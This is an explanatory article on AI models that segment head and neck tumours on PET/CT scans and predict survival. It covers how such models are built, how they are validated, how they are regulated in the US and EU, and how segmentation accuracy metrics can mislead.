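# Medical image segmentation and survival prediction models in hospitals: validation, regulation and reuse

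## What these models do and who is involved

Medical image segmentation marks which parts of a scan belong to an organ, a tumour or some other structure. Survival prediction estimates the chance that an event, such as death or the return of a cancer, will not have happened by a given time. Hospitals use AI models for both. In cancer care, segmentation can inform survival prediction, because the outline of a tumour gives its size, which has some bearing on how long a patient is likely to live. Either kind of model may legally count as a medical device, depending on what its maker says it is for.

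### A scan as a grid of numbers

A computed tomography (CT) scan is a stack of X-ray cross-sections, which a computer stores as a three-dimensional grid. Each cell of the grid, called a voxel, is a three-dimensional pixel that holds one number. According to *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* (Kohli, Summers and Geis, 2017), a single CT image is typically 512 by 512 pixels, and one examination may have well over 1,000 images. At that size, 300 images contain nearly 79 million voxels. The number in a CT voxel reflects how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units, a fixed scale on which water is 0 and air is −1000. Hardly any other kind of scan has a fixed scale.

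Positron emission tomography (PET) measures tissue activity rather than anatomy. The patient receives an injection of a radioactive substance similar to sugar, most often FDG, and the scanner records where it collects. Tissue takes up FDG in proportion to the rate at which it uses glucose, according to MSD Manuals' *Positron Emission Tomography (PET)*, so many tumours appear bright, as do some healthy tissues. A combined PET/CT scanner produces a PET image and a CT image in one session, and software aligns them.

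Voxel size differs from hospital to hospital. *A Multimodal and Multi-centric Head and Neck Cancer Dataset* (Saeed, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) lists the scanner settings for a public collection of scans from ten hospitals. A typical PET voxel from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston has a volume of about 97 cubic millimetres, compared with about 4 for one from the newest scanner in Brest. A lymph node one centimetre across fills about five of the Houston voxels and nearly 130 of the Brest ones. Developers usually resample all scans to a common voxel size before training, but this cannot restore detail that the scanner never recorded.

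### From the grid to a labelled map

Most networks that outline tumours descend from *U-Net*, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed to classify every pixel of a microscope image after training on few hand-labelled images. This is difficult because the right label for a pixel depends on its surroundings. A bright spot on a PET scan, for example, may be a cancerous lymph node or a working throat muscle. Earlier networks that used larger patches of the image had more context but located structures less precisely.

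U-Net has two halves. The first, the contracting path, passes small filters over the image (3 by 3 pixels in the original U-Net), each responding to a local pattern, and then shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block. After several rounds, each remaining value summarises a wide region but no longer records where in that region anything was. The second half, the expanding path, enlarges the grid again in steps. At each step, the network places a copy of the map from the matching stage of the first half beside the enlarged one to restore fine detail. The last layer gives every pixel a score for each class. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, describe the three-dimensional version, which processes whole volumes and so also has context across slices.

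Schanne, Cuenot and colleagues built a fairly typical segmentation model for head and neck cancer, described in *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep-learning segmentation model* (2026). The model takes two grids, the CT and the PET, and produces three grids of probabilities: one for background, one for the primary tumour and one for the lymph nodes to which the cancer has spread. A cut-off of 0.5 turns the probabilities into a mask, which is a grid of labels, and the contour on the clinician's screen is the edge of that mask. Voxels with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, so the contour looks equally certain all the way round.

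The filters start as random numbers. During training, the network labels scans on which someone has already drawn the contours. A formula measures the mismatch between the network's labels and those contours, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the filters to reduce it. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

### What clinicians do with a contour

To plan treatment, radiation oncologists must draw contours around the gross tumour volume (what shows on the scan), the clinical target volume, which also includes suspected microscopic spread, and the organs at risk, which the beam should spare. Schanne and colleagues describe this manual work as labour-intensive and say that neural networks already do well on the organs. Tumours are harder because they have irregular shapes and grow across anatomical boundaries. The clinical target volume is harder still because microscopic spread does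 not show on a scan, so the oncologist has to infer it from how such cancers behave.

A contour also gives the tumour's volume, which is the number of voxels inside it multiplied by the volume of one voxel. Andrearczyk (2023) also mentions total lesion glycolysis, which is roughly the tumour's volume multiplied by its average FDG uptake. Clinicians already use PET to monitor treatment and check for recurrence, as MD Anderson's *Standardized uptake value (SUV) numbers on PET scans* (2024) explains to patients. Comparing the volumes from successive scans shows how much a tumour has grown or shrunk.

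How accurate a contour must be depends on its use. A border that is always two millimetres too tight may still show correctly that a tumour is shrinking, but in radiotherapy planning it could leave some live tumour with less than the full dose.

Models are trained and tested against existing contours, known as the reference standard. Many papers call these contours "ground truth", which overstates their accuracy. The hospitals in Saeed and colleagues' collection produced theirs in different ways. In Poitiers, an automatic method outlined the tumour on PET and one expert corrected it. Three Canadian hospitals supplied contours that a radiation oncologist had drawn for treatment, some of them on a separate planning scan. In Nantes, a neural network drew the first version and a physician reviewed it. Experts then checked the contours against shared guidelines and redrew some, often smaller than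 the radiotherapy originals. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that considerable inconsistency remained. The term "expert" is also used loosely. *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease*, a review, reports that in some studies trained students drew the contours and a clinician validated them.

### Survival models and censoring

A survival model takes in what is known about a patient at a starting point such as the day of diagnosis, including age, smoking history, stage and perhaps tumour volume. It produces a curve showing the probability that an event, such as death, has not yet happened at each time $t$. This is written $S(t) = P(T > t)$, where $T$ is the time of the event. Two-year survival is the height of the curve at two years. The event can also be something other than death, such as relapse. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues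 (2003) also use "survival time" for the time from remission to relapse.

Some models produce only a risk score instead of a survival curve, with a higher score meaning a worse outlook. *HERMES* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages several such scores. A risk score can rank patients correctly without showing whether a given patient's chance of survival is 50 or 80 percent.

For each past patient, the developer needs the starting data, the time to the event or last contact, and a marker of whether the event occurred, as *DeepSurv* describes. The marker matters because follow-up is rarely complete. Suppose one patient died at 14 months, a second was alive at a visit after three years, and a third came for a check-up at nine months and then moved abroad. The first patient did not survive two years and the second did, but the third patient's two-year outcome is unknown. Statisticians call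 her censored, because the hospital knows only that she lived at least nine months.

An ordinary classifier sorts cases into yes and no, so it can't handle the woman who moved abroad after nine months, whose two-year outcome is unknown. Counting her as a survivor overstates survival. Leaving her out discards nine months of information and biases the sample towards sicker patients, because a hospital usually knows about an early death but knows that someone reached two years only if it kept track of them. *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* (2026) had to exclude patients whose status at 180 days was unknown from its classifier, but kept everyone in its survival model. *SurvICL* (2026) describes one way to keep such patients, which is to divide time into intervals and count a censored patient only in the intervals before she was lost to follow-up. With three-month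 intervals, the woman who moved abroad contributes three intervals.

The usual methods assume that censored patients have the same prospects as those who remain under observation, as the abstract of *Survival analysis part I* states. This is plausible if a patient left for a new job, but not if the patient became too ill to travel to the clinic.

### HECKTOR, a task that joins the two

HECKTOR, a public competition for head and neck cancer models, began in 2020 alongside MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing. For the 2026 edition, each team must submit one program that uses PET/CT scans and clinical data to outline the primary tumour and affected lymph nodes, assign the T and N stages (standard grades for the primary tumour and for spread to the nodes), and predict recurrence-free survival.

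Teams connect these steps differently. In Wang and colleagues' entry, the survival networks process a block of the scan centred on the predicted tumour mask, so if the mask is in the wrong place, they process the wrong tissue. *BRACHIO* (2026), another entry, uses the shape of the mask for staging but predicts recurrence from PET image features and clinical data. An error in the mask therefore affects more of the later steps in some designs than in others.

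HECKTOR's *Lesion Detection and Segmentation* defines the outcome as the time from the end of radiotherapy to recurrence, and patients who die without a recurrence are censored. Censoring assumes that these patients have the same chance of a later recurrence as those still being followed, which is doubtful because a dead patient cannot relapse. Saeed and colleagues describe the event in the 2025 data as "recurrence or death". Neither definition is two-year survival, so a hospital could not rely on a HECKTOR model to estimate it.

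### One patient, five places for an error

Imagine a hospital that wants a model to outline head and neck tumours on PET/CT and pass the tumour volume to a second model, which predicts two-year survival. A 61-year-old man with a tumour at the base of the tongue has his scan on a Monday. The first model labels 18,400 voxels of one cubic millimetre as tumour, or 18.4 millilitres. The second combines that volume with his age, smoking history and clinical stage and puts his chance of being alive in two years at 71 percent. On Thursday the surgeons, oncologists and radiologists who discuss his treatment have the contour and the percentage in front of them. Things can go wrong at each step:

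1. **The scan.** The man may move between the CT and the PET, so that the two grids no longer line up. Or the hospital's scanner and settings may differ from those behind the training data.
2. **The contour.** The network may miss a node or take in healthy muscle. It may also draw one of several defensible borders: Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, points out that more than one contour can be plausible even when the scans match the training data.
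3. **The volume.** Small shifts of the border add up. For a round tumour of 18.4 millilitres, a border one millimetre further out adds about a fifth to the volume. There is also the question of whether "tumour volume" includes the lymph nodes. If the makers of the two models answered it differently, nothing in the figure 18.4 gives the mismatch away.
4. **The survival estimate.** The second model may come from patients with other treatments or at other stages of disease, or from volumes that doctors measured by hand.
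5. **The discussion.** The 71 percent summarises what happened to broadly similar patients under the treatments they had. It does not tell the team how this man would fare with surgery instead of radiotherapy, and someone who reads it that way makes a mistake even though both models worked as designed.

### Which data a test used

Testing is needed to find out how common such errors are, and the results depend greatly on whose scans are used. Development data are the cases developers use to build the model and choose its settings. Internal test data are cases they set aside from the same source. External data come from a place or period not used in development.

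Schanne and colleagues used data from 524 patients at nine hospitals. They developed the network on 474 of them using five-fold cross-validation. This meant training on four fifths of the cases, checking on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth had been used for checking. They held back the other 50 patients to test the network on new cases. This was an internal test because those patients came from the same group of hospitals.

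In the HECKTOR competition, Wang and colleagues had training data from 782 patients at eight hospitals. They then received a score on about 50 patients whose labels the organisers kept hidden. The competition's final test includes hospitals absent from the training data. The organisers do not release the test scans; according to HECKTOR's *Dataset Description*, teams submit their software and the competition's platform runs it.

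Machine learning and medicine use the word "validation" differently. Machine learning researchers often use "validation set" for data that help them choose between versions of a model, while in medicine "external validation" means testing a finished model on patients from outside the group used to develop it. If a model has been externally tested in Nantes, a hospital elsewhere still has to test it on its own scanner and patients, which is called local validation.

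### Who can see what

Six parties have a stake in the man's 71 percent, and they have very unequal views of the model that produced it.

| Party | Role | What it can usually see of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds and trains the model | Code, internal weights, training data, and the versions that failed |
| Manufacturer | Answers in law for design, evidence and labelling; often the same firm as the developer | As much as the developer if it built the model itself, plus complaints from users |
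| Regulator | Oversees devices on the market | Mainly documents and test results from the manufacturer |
| Hospital | Chooses, installs and runs the model | Instructions, published studies, the output on its own patients and, later, what happened to them |
| Clinician | Uses the contour and the estimate | The contour on top of the scan; the percentage, often without its reasons |
| Patient | Lives with the decision | Whatever the clinician passes on |

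Of the parties involved, hospitals vary most in how much of a model they can see. Hartsock and colleagues note that some radiology models are proprietary and that hospitals cannot adapt them or run them on their own computers. Saeed and colleagues, by contrast, published the code and trained weights of their baseline models, so any hospital can run and test them. Access to the weights does not explain how a model produces its results, though, and even the fairly small segmentation network that Wang and colleagues use has about 14 million weights.

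Clinicians can check a segmentation model's contour more easily than a survival estimate. A radiologist can compare the contour with the scan and spot a missed node within seconds. Nobody can check a 71 percent chance of two-year survival when the model produces it, and even two years later, either outcome for a single patient is consistent with the estimate. Checking the model's estimates requires outcomes from many similar patients, and the hospital, rather than the company that sold it the model, holds those records.

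## Intended use and the rules that follow from it

A model's intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what the software is for, which patients it is used on, who uses it and in what setting. EU law calls this the "intended purpose". Regulators classify software by this statement, and whether they examine the evidence for a model before hospitals can buy it depends mainly on it. Two products with identical code can therefore face very different rules.

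The maker of the PET/CT software in the running example could describe it in any of these ways:

- Research measurement: "Measures tumour volume on PET/CT scans for research. Not for use in patient care."
- Draft contours: "Drafts contours of head and neck tumours on PET/CT scans of adults, for a radiation oncologist to edit before planning treatment."
- Survival estimate: "Estimates two-year survival in adults with head and neck cancer, to guide the choice of treatment."

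| | Research measurement | Draft contours | Survival estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device in the US? | No | Yes | Yes if it analyses the scan; otherwise the regulator may choose not to enforce the rules |
| Likely US route to market | None needed | Comparison with an earlier device | Full device review if it analyses the scan; possibly none if it does not |
| EU device class | Not a device | Probably IIb | IIa, IIb or III, depending on the wording |
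| High-risk under the EU AI Act? | No | Yes | Yes |

### What counts as intended use

In the US, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act treats a product as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, can infer that intention from the product's label, advertising, sales talks and design. EU authorities look at the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the manufacturer's own clinical evaluation. Labelling a tool "for research" is therefore unlikely to exempt it from device rules if the company's sales staff show doctors how to plan treatment with it.

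Even an honest research label does not stop a hospital from using a tool to treat patients. Suppose a doctor copies the 18.4 millilitres from the research tool into the notes of the man with the tongue tumour, and the treatment team relies on the figure. The company's intended use has not changed, but the hospital is now basing treatment on a number that no regulator has reviewed and that the company never offered for treatment.

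The statement also determines what the evidence has to cover. The contouring tool needs tests on adults with head and neck cancer who had PET/CT, and results from CT alone would not be enough. Good contours would not support the survival claim, which requires data on how long patients lived. Because both clinical statements mention only adults, neither covers a 15-year-old.

### Three routes to the US market

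The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. Most AI devices are in class II and reach the market through a 510(k), a notice that the manufacturer files before selling the product. The manufacturer must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a consultancy, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technology or differences that do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA usually decides within 90 days of its own review time, but the median AI device in 2025 took 142 days from submission to clearance.

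If a device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, which the FDA aims to decide within 150 review days. A device authorized this way can then serve as the predicate for later ones. The FDA describes the 510(k) route for those later devices as "less burdensome", according to *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Class III devices need premarket approval, which typically requires the manufacturer's own clinical evidence instead of a comparison with a predicate.

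The contouring tool would probably go through a 510(k), because it has many candidate predicates. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023) lists a head and neck segmentation system from Ever Fortune.AI, which the agency cleared in April 2022. Contouring products from Siemens, MIM Software and Radformation share its product code, the FDA's label for a type of device. But Ever Fortune.AI's product has "CT" in its name, while the hospital's model also uses PET. The manufacturer would have to show that the added PET data raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, or find a closer predicate.

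A few words can change the tool's regulatory category. If the manufacturer wrote that the software "finds lymph nodes that the radiologist may have missed", it would be describing computer-aided detection, which the FDA regulates separately from software that scores how suspicious a lesion looks. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency does not accept that the two are interchangeable. A test of whether software finds lesions does not measure whether a diagnostic score is right for a lesion that the doctor has already marked.

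Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, the FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in early September 2026, of which 1,553 came through 510(k)s, 40 through De Novo requests and 21 through premarket approval.

Counts for earlier dates disagree. Trade press reported 1,451 authorised devices by the end of 2025, and another consultancy, Innolitics, counted 295 clearances in that year. IntuitionLabs counted by decision date in the September 2026 version of the FDA's list and found 1,433 devices by the end of 2025, including 335 from that year. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) used a March 2026 download of the list and found 1,430 and 331. The FDA finds AI devices largely by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and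 it often adds them late. Late additions can explain why an early count for 2025 is low, but not why the 1,451 total is higher than the later ones. All these figures also overstate the number of separate products, because an updated version that needed its own submission gets its own entry.

### The decision-support exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out the four conditions that such software must meet:

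1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

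The contouring tool fails the first condition. The FDA interprets the law to mean that software analyzes an image if it measures something on the image or identifies a structure in it (*Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 6 January 2026 and replaced on 29 January). The tool still fails if a radiation oncologist edits every contour, because human review is relevant only to the fourth condition and the software must meet all four.

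The survival estimate is a harder case, and the January guidance changed how the FDA treats it. In the 2022 version, the FDA treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic or treatment output, so the software failed the third condition. The agency has now deleted that statement, but it still holds that software with a single specific output fails the condition, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out. Under a new policy of enforcement discretion, however, it does not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA can withdraw this policy without any change in the law.

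One example in FDA (2026) is close to the hospital's survival model. The software uses clinical characteristics and published evidence to estimate the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A professional reviews the estimate while planning the transplant and discussing it with the patient. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against this software. It would enforce them if the software used medical images, or if it predicted death during an operation from near real-time measurements to guide immediate care.

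The tumour volume is the only one of the survival model's four inputs that comes from a scan, and its legal status depends on how it reaches the model. FDA generally accepts a device's results as medical information when they are used in line with the device's labelling, and it also accepts a radiologist's report. A volume that a radiologist measured and reported therefore probably qualifies. A volume from the contouring tool may not qualify if the tool's label covers only treatment planning, and a volume from the research tool has no device labelling to rely on. If a single program reads the scan and produces the percentage, it analyses an image and is a device. Device rules could therefore apply to the man's 71 percent in some of these cases and not others, even if the arithmetic is the same.

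The phrase "clinically appropriate" is harder to apply. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA does not define how developers should decide that only one recommendation is appropriate. The phrase fits a tool that recommends an antibiotic, where there may be one right choice. It fits a probability less well, although the lung transplant example suggests that the FDA is willing to apply it to one. If the survival software also recommended radiotherapy for a man who could reasonably have surgery instead, the policy would not cover it, because more than one option would be appropriate.

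The fourth condition is less demanding for a complex model than it may seem. The FDA recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected inputs and come with a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, so that doctors can judge whether the tested patients resemble their own. It does not require anyone to trace how the model turned four inputs into 71 percent, so a doctor who could notice a wrong stage would still be unable to tell that the percentage was ten points too high.

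### Guidance that is still unfinished

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI models that count as devices, covering what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a device throughout its life. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as a second-tier priority. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final guidance is not binding, but manufacturers tend to follow it because it describes what reviewers expect.

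In August 2026, FDA (2026) also issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper set no new requirements. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts questioned the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

### Rule 11 and the AI Act in Europe

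The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has no exemption like the American one. Its definition of a device explicitly includes products for the prediction and prognosis of disease, so software that estimates survival for individual patients is a device whether or not it uses a scan. The research tool is not a device as long as it has no medical purpose.

Rule 11 of the MDR sets the class of most medical software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause serious harm. It is in class IIb if they could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I, and its manufacturers can generally declare compliance themselves. For class IIa and above, a notified body must assess the manufacturer's quality system and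 technical documentation. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states authorise and manufacturers pay to do these assessments.

Read literally, the classification rule could put almost any cancer software in class III, since a bad decision about cancer can kill. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states' authorities, is more graduated. For a patient in a critical condition, it puts software that only informs a decision in class IIa, software that drives the management of the patient in IIb, and software that diagnoses or treats in III. The survival estimate intended "to guide the choice of treatment" would most naturally be class IIb. Its manufacturer could argue for IIa by writing "to provide additional information" instead, but a notified body might not accept that the difference was real. The contouring tool probably belongs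 in IIb, because radiotherapy equipment is in that class and a wrong contour can send radiation to the wrong place.

Manufacturers in the EU prepare a clinical evaluation instead of the predicate comparison used in a 510(k). They may use data from an equivalent device if they show that the two devices are closely similar, technically and clinically. Under EU guidance on software, the manufacturer of the survival model would need evidence that tumour volume and the other inputs are related to survival, that the program calculates its output correctly, and that the estimates are accurate for the patients named in the intended purpose.

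The AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. Both the contouring tool and the survival estimate are therefore high-risk. The Act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research. The manufacturer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, design it for human oversight, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. The hospital must, among other things, follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs.

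These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to begin on 2 August 2027, but in 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 August 2028. They begin earlier, on 2 December 2027, for some uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage of patients. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the MDR that could change the rules again. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it. The reform would rewrite Rule 11 to tie the class more closely to the seriousness of the patient's condition, and some software now in class IIa would drop to class I. That software would no longer need a notified body, so it would also cease to be high-risk under the AI Act. The hospital's two clinical tools would be unlikely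 to benefit because cancer is a serious condition.

The proposal would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission could then add those requirements through the device rules. Supporters want manufacturers to deal with one set of rules instead of two. Until the Commission acted, however, manufacturers of AI devices would have few AI-specific duties beyond those in the MDR.

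Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which derive from older EU directives and put much stand-alone software in class I. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency plans to move more of it into higher classes. In the meantime, British hospitals can also buy devices with the EU's CE mark, which shows that they meet EU rules. Northern Ireland follows the MDR.

### Too much regulation or too little

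Some developers and lawyers say that such rules make products worse. Under the FDA's earlier decision-support policy, for example, software had to offer several recommendations to avoid being classed as a device. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics thought this forced developers to add artificial choices even where clinical guidelines recommended a single best option. The January 2026 guidance largely removes that problem for software that does not analyse images.

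In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the Australian company Harrison.ai says that AI assists with only about 1 percent of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region, and blames regulation. It petitioned the FDA to let manufacturers that already had a clearance for certain kinds of radiology software sell further products of those kinds without a new 510(k). In return, the manufacturers would monitor the products after sale, publish information about them and train users. The company argued that the existing controls for detection and diagnosis software were largely the same, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

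Low use of AI in American hospitals is weak evidence that clearance limits adoption. Carey notes that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k)s in 2025 alone, so hospitals have many to choose from. Limited insurance payment is another possible cause. IntuitionLabs cites a trade report that by mid-2024 Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, had assigned payment to only about ten AI devices.

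The FDA refused the petition in April 2026. It reported that over several years it had put on hold every 510(k) it eventually cleared under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. The reasons always included problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software, which is evidence against treating one clearance as a reliable sign of competence with the next product, though a hold can result from poor paperwork as well as from a poor device. The agency suggested that manufacturers use pre-approved change plans to get some of what they wanted.

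Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) acknowledged that the petition identified real difficulties but called the proposal inadequate and potentially harmful. In September the FDA confirmed its refusal in a final order (康, 2026, *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*).

Other critics think clearance proves too little. A team at MIT looked for registered prospective trials of 1,357 AI devices and found them for only 34, or 2.5 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. For radiology tools, the share was 0.3 percent. Another review, cited by IntuitionLabs, covered 691 devices and found randomised trial data reported for 1.6 percent and patient health outcomes for fewer than 1 percent. The FDA warns that public summaries leave out most of what a full submission may contain,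 so such reviews can miss evidence, but hospitals usually cannot read the full submissions either.

How much these complaints matter depends on the intended use. The research tool's maker avoids the cost of regulation and the need to produce evidence for regulators only by giving up the right to sell the tool for patient care. That is a reasonable trade-off unless doctors start using the results to treat patients anyway.

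The first complaint is weak for the contouring tool. Software that analyses scans for patient care falls under device law however its maker words the description, so the maker has no reason to remove features to avoid regulation. The exemption Harrison.ai wanted would not have helped either, because its petition did not cover contouring. The second complaint is stronger, but a trial with survival as its outcome may not be the right remedy. A radiation oncologist reviews and edits each contour, so a study of how accurate the edited contours are and how long they take would provide most of the information a hospital needs. A 510(k) may include such a study, but it does not show how the tool performs on that hospital's scanner.

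Both complaints are strongest for the survival estimate. Its American developer has a strong reason to leave out the scan and ask doctors to type in the volume. BRACHIO, the HECKTOR entry that predicts recurrence partly from PET image features, would be a device if its maker sold it for patient care, whereas a model that used only typed-in facts might escape enforcement. If the image features improve the predictions, patients get worse predictions when developers drop those features for legal reasons. The simpler version could also reach the hospital without any regulator checking whether its percentages are right.

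The FDA refused the petition and rejected the claim that radiologists can readily detect harmful changes in diagnostic software by looking at the images, because the true diagnosis may not be known in time. That reasoning is even stronger for a two-year survival estimate. Yet under the January guidance, US rules can be stricter for a contour than for a survival estimate, although the contour is far easier to check. In the EU, a notified body would review both.

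## Measuring the accuracy of a segmentation

Regulators and hospitals need to know how closely a model's contours match the reference standard. Several formulas measure this match, and the choice matters because the same contour can score well on one and badly on another.

### Four common scores

The Dice score measures overlap. If $A$ is the set of voxels inside the reference contour and $B$ is the set inside the model's contour, then

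$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where the bars stand for the number of voxels. Suppose the reference has 1,000 voxels, the model marks 900, and 800 are in both. Dice is 1,600 / 1,900, or 0.84. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared voxels by all the voxels in either contour, which gives 800 / 1,100, or 0.73. The two scores carry the same information, since IoU equals Dice / (2 − Dice), so a paper that reports both has made only one measurement.

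In this example the model missed 200 tumour voxels and marked 100 healthy voxels as tumour, yet the tumour volume it measured is only 10 percent too small. Missed and wrongly marked voxels offset each other in the volume, but both reduce the overlap.

The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95) measures how far apart the boundaries of two segmentations are. The software measures the distance from each point on one boundary to the nearest point on the other, then takes the 95th percentile of these distances. It repeats this in the other direction and keeps the larger result. Leaving out the largest 5 percent of distances prevents one stray voxel from determining the score.

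Surface Dice, also called normalised surface distance, is the share of the two segmentation boundaries that lies within a chosen tolerance of each other. In medical imaging, the tolerance is typically 1 to 3 millimetres, according to *MeshMetrics* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2025).

The table shows how the scores respond to three errors, assuming round lesions and voxels of one cubic millimetre.

| Error | Dice | IoU | HD95 | Surface Dice (2 mm) | Lesions found |
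|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border 1 mm too tight on a tumour of 18.4 ml | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1 mm | 1.00 | 1 of 1 |
| Border 1 mm too tight on a lymph node 1 cm across | 0.68 | 0.51 | 1 mm | 1.00 | 1 of 1 |
| Tumour of 1,000 voxels perfect, lesion of 20 voxels 4 cm away missed | 0.99 | 0.98 | about 40 mm | 0.96 | 1 of 2 |

A one-millimetre boundary error lowers Dice much more for a small node than for a large tumour, because a layer of that thickness makes up a larger share of a small object's volume. A Dice of 0.7 may therefore be poor for a large tumour and respectable for a small node. Dice is also insensitive to boundary shape. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two predictions that have very different outlines but the same Dice.

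HD95 is measured in millimetres, so a radiation oncologist can compare it with the safety margins in a treatment plan. But Rusanov, Ebert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* that it can be the same for a contour that is slightly off everywhere and for one with a single large error. Surface Dice does not penalise differences within a set tolerance, which clinicians would not bother to correct, but beyond that tolerance a gap of 4 millimetres counts the same as one of 40. Rusanov and colleagues add that the tolerance should vary with the organ and the position on its surface instead of being a single number.

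Distance scores also depend on the software that calculates them. Podobnik and Vrtovec compared 11 open-source tools and found that, for the same pair of contours, HD95 could differ by more than 100 millimetres and surface Dice by more than 30 percentage points. The tools extract the boundary from the mask in different ways, and some use different definitions. They also assume that the points on the boundary are evenly spaced, which is rarely true. HD95 values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless both papers name their software.

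### Counting lesions one by one

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem than a loose border. The model outlines the 1,000-voxel tumour perfectly but misses the patient's only other lesion, which is 20 voxels. Dice is still 2,000 / 2,020, or 0.99. With the coarse voxels of the Houston scanner described earlier, a 20-voxel lesion would be a lymph node about 1.5 centimetres across. Missing it could change the patient's stage or leave the node out of the radiation target.

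HD95 is above zero here only because the small lesion makes up about 7 percent of the total reference boundary, just more than the 5 percent that HD95 leaves out. If the main tumour had 2,000 voxels instead of 1,000, the lesion's share would fall to about 4 percent and HD95 would be zero.

Testers therefore have to count lesions separately. Recall is the share of real lesions that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's lesions that are real. The F1 score combines the two. All three depend on what counts as finding a lesion. *Metrics or Mirage?* (Urooj, Ul Abdien and Madan, 2026) tested models that outline polyps in colonoscopy images. One of them, Polyp-PVT, found 90 percent of the polyps if any overlap counted, but 79 percent if the IoU had to be at least 0.5.

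Kataria, Sabin and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models*, measured how often models miss lesions on PET/CT. They tested LesionTracer, which won a 2024 competition on whole-body scans, on a public collection of such scans. Even when one overlapping voxel counted as a detection, LesionTracer missed at least one lesion in 67 percent of the 489 patients with tumours. It missed 55 percent of lesions under 15 millimetres across, compared with 9 percent of those over 30. Five released models all missed the same 1,620 of 8,620 lesions, so using a second model as a check would not have helped much with the hardest ones. Some of the smallest may be stray fragments in the reference contours, but the models also all missed some lesions larger than a millilitre.

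The missed lesions hardly affected total tumour volume, making up 0.3 percent of it for the median patient. A contour could therefore give the hospital's survival model an accurate volume and still be unsafe for planning radiotherapy.

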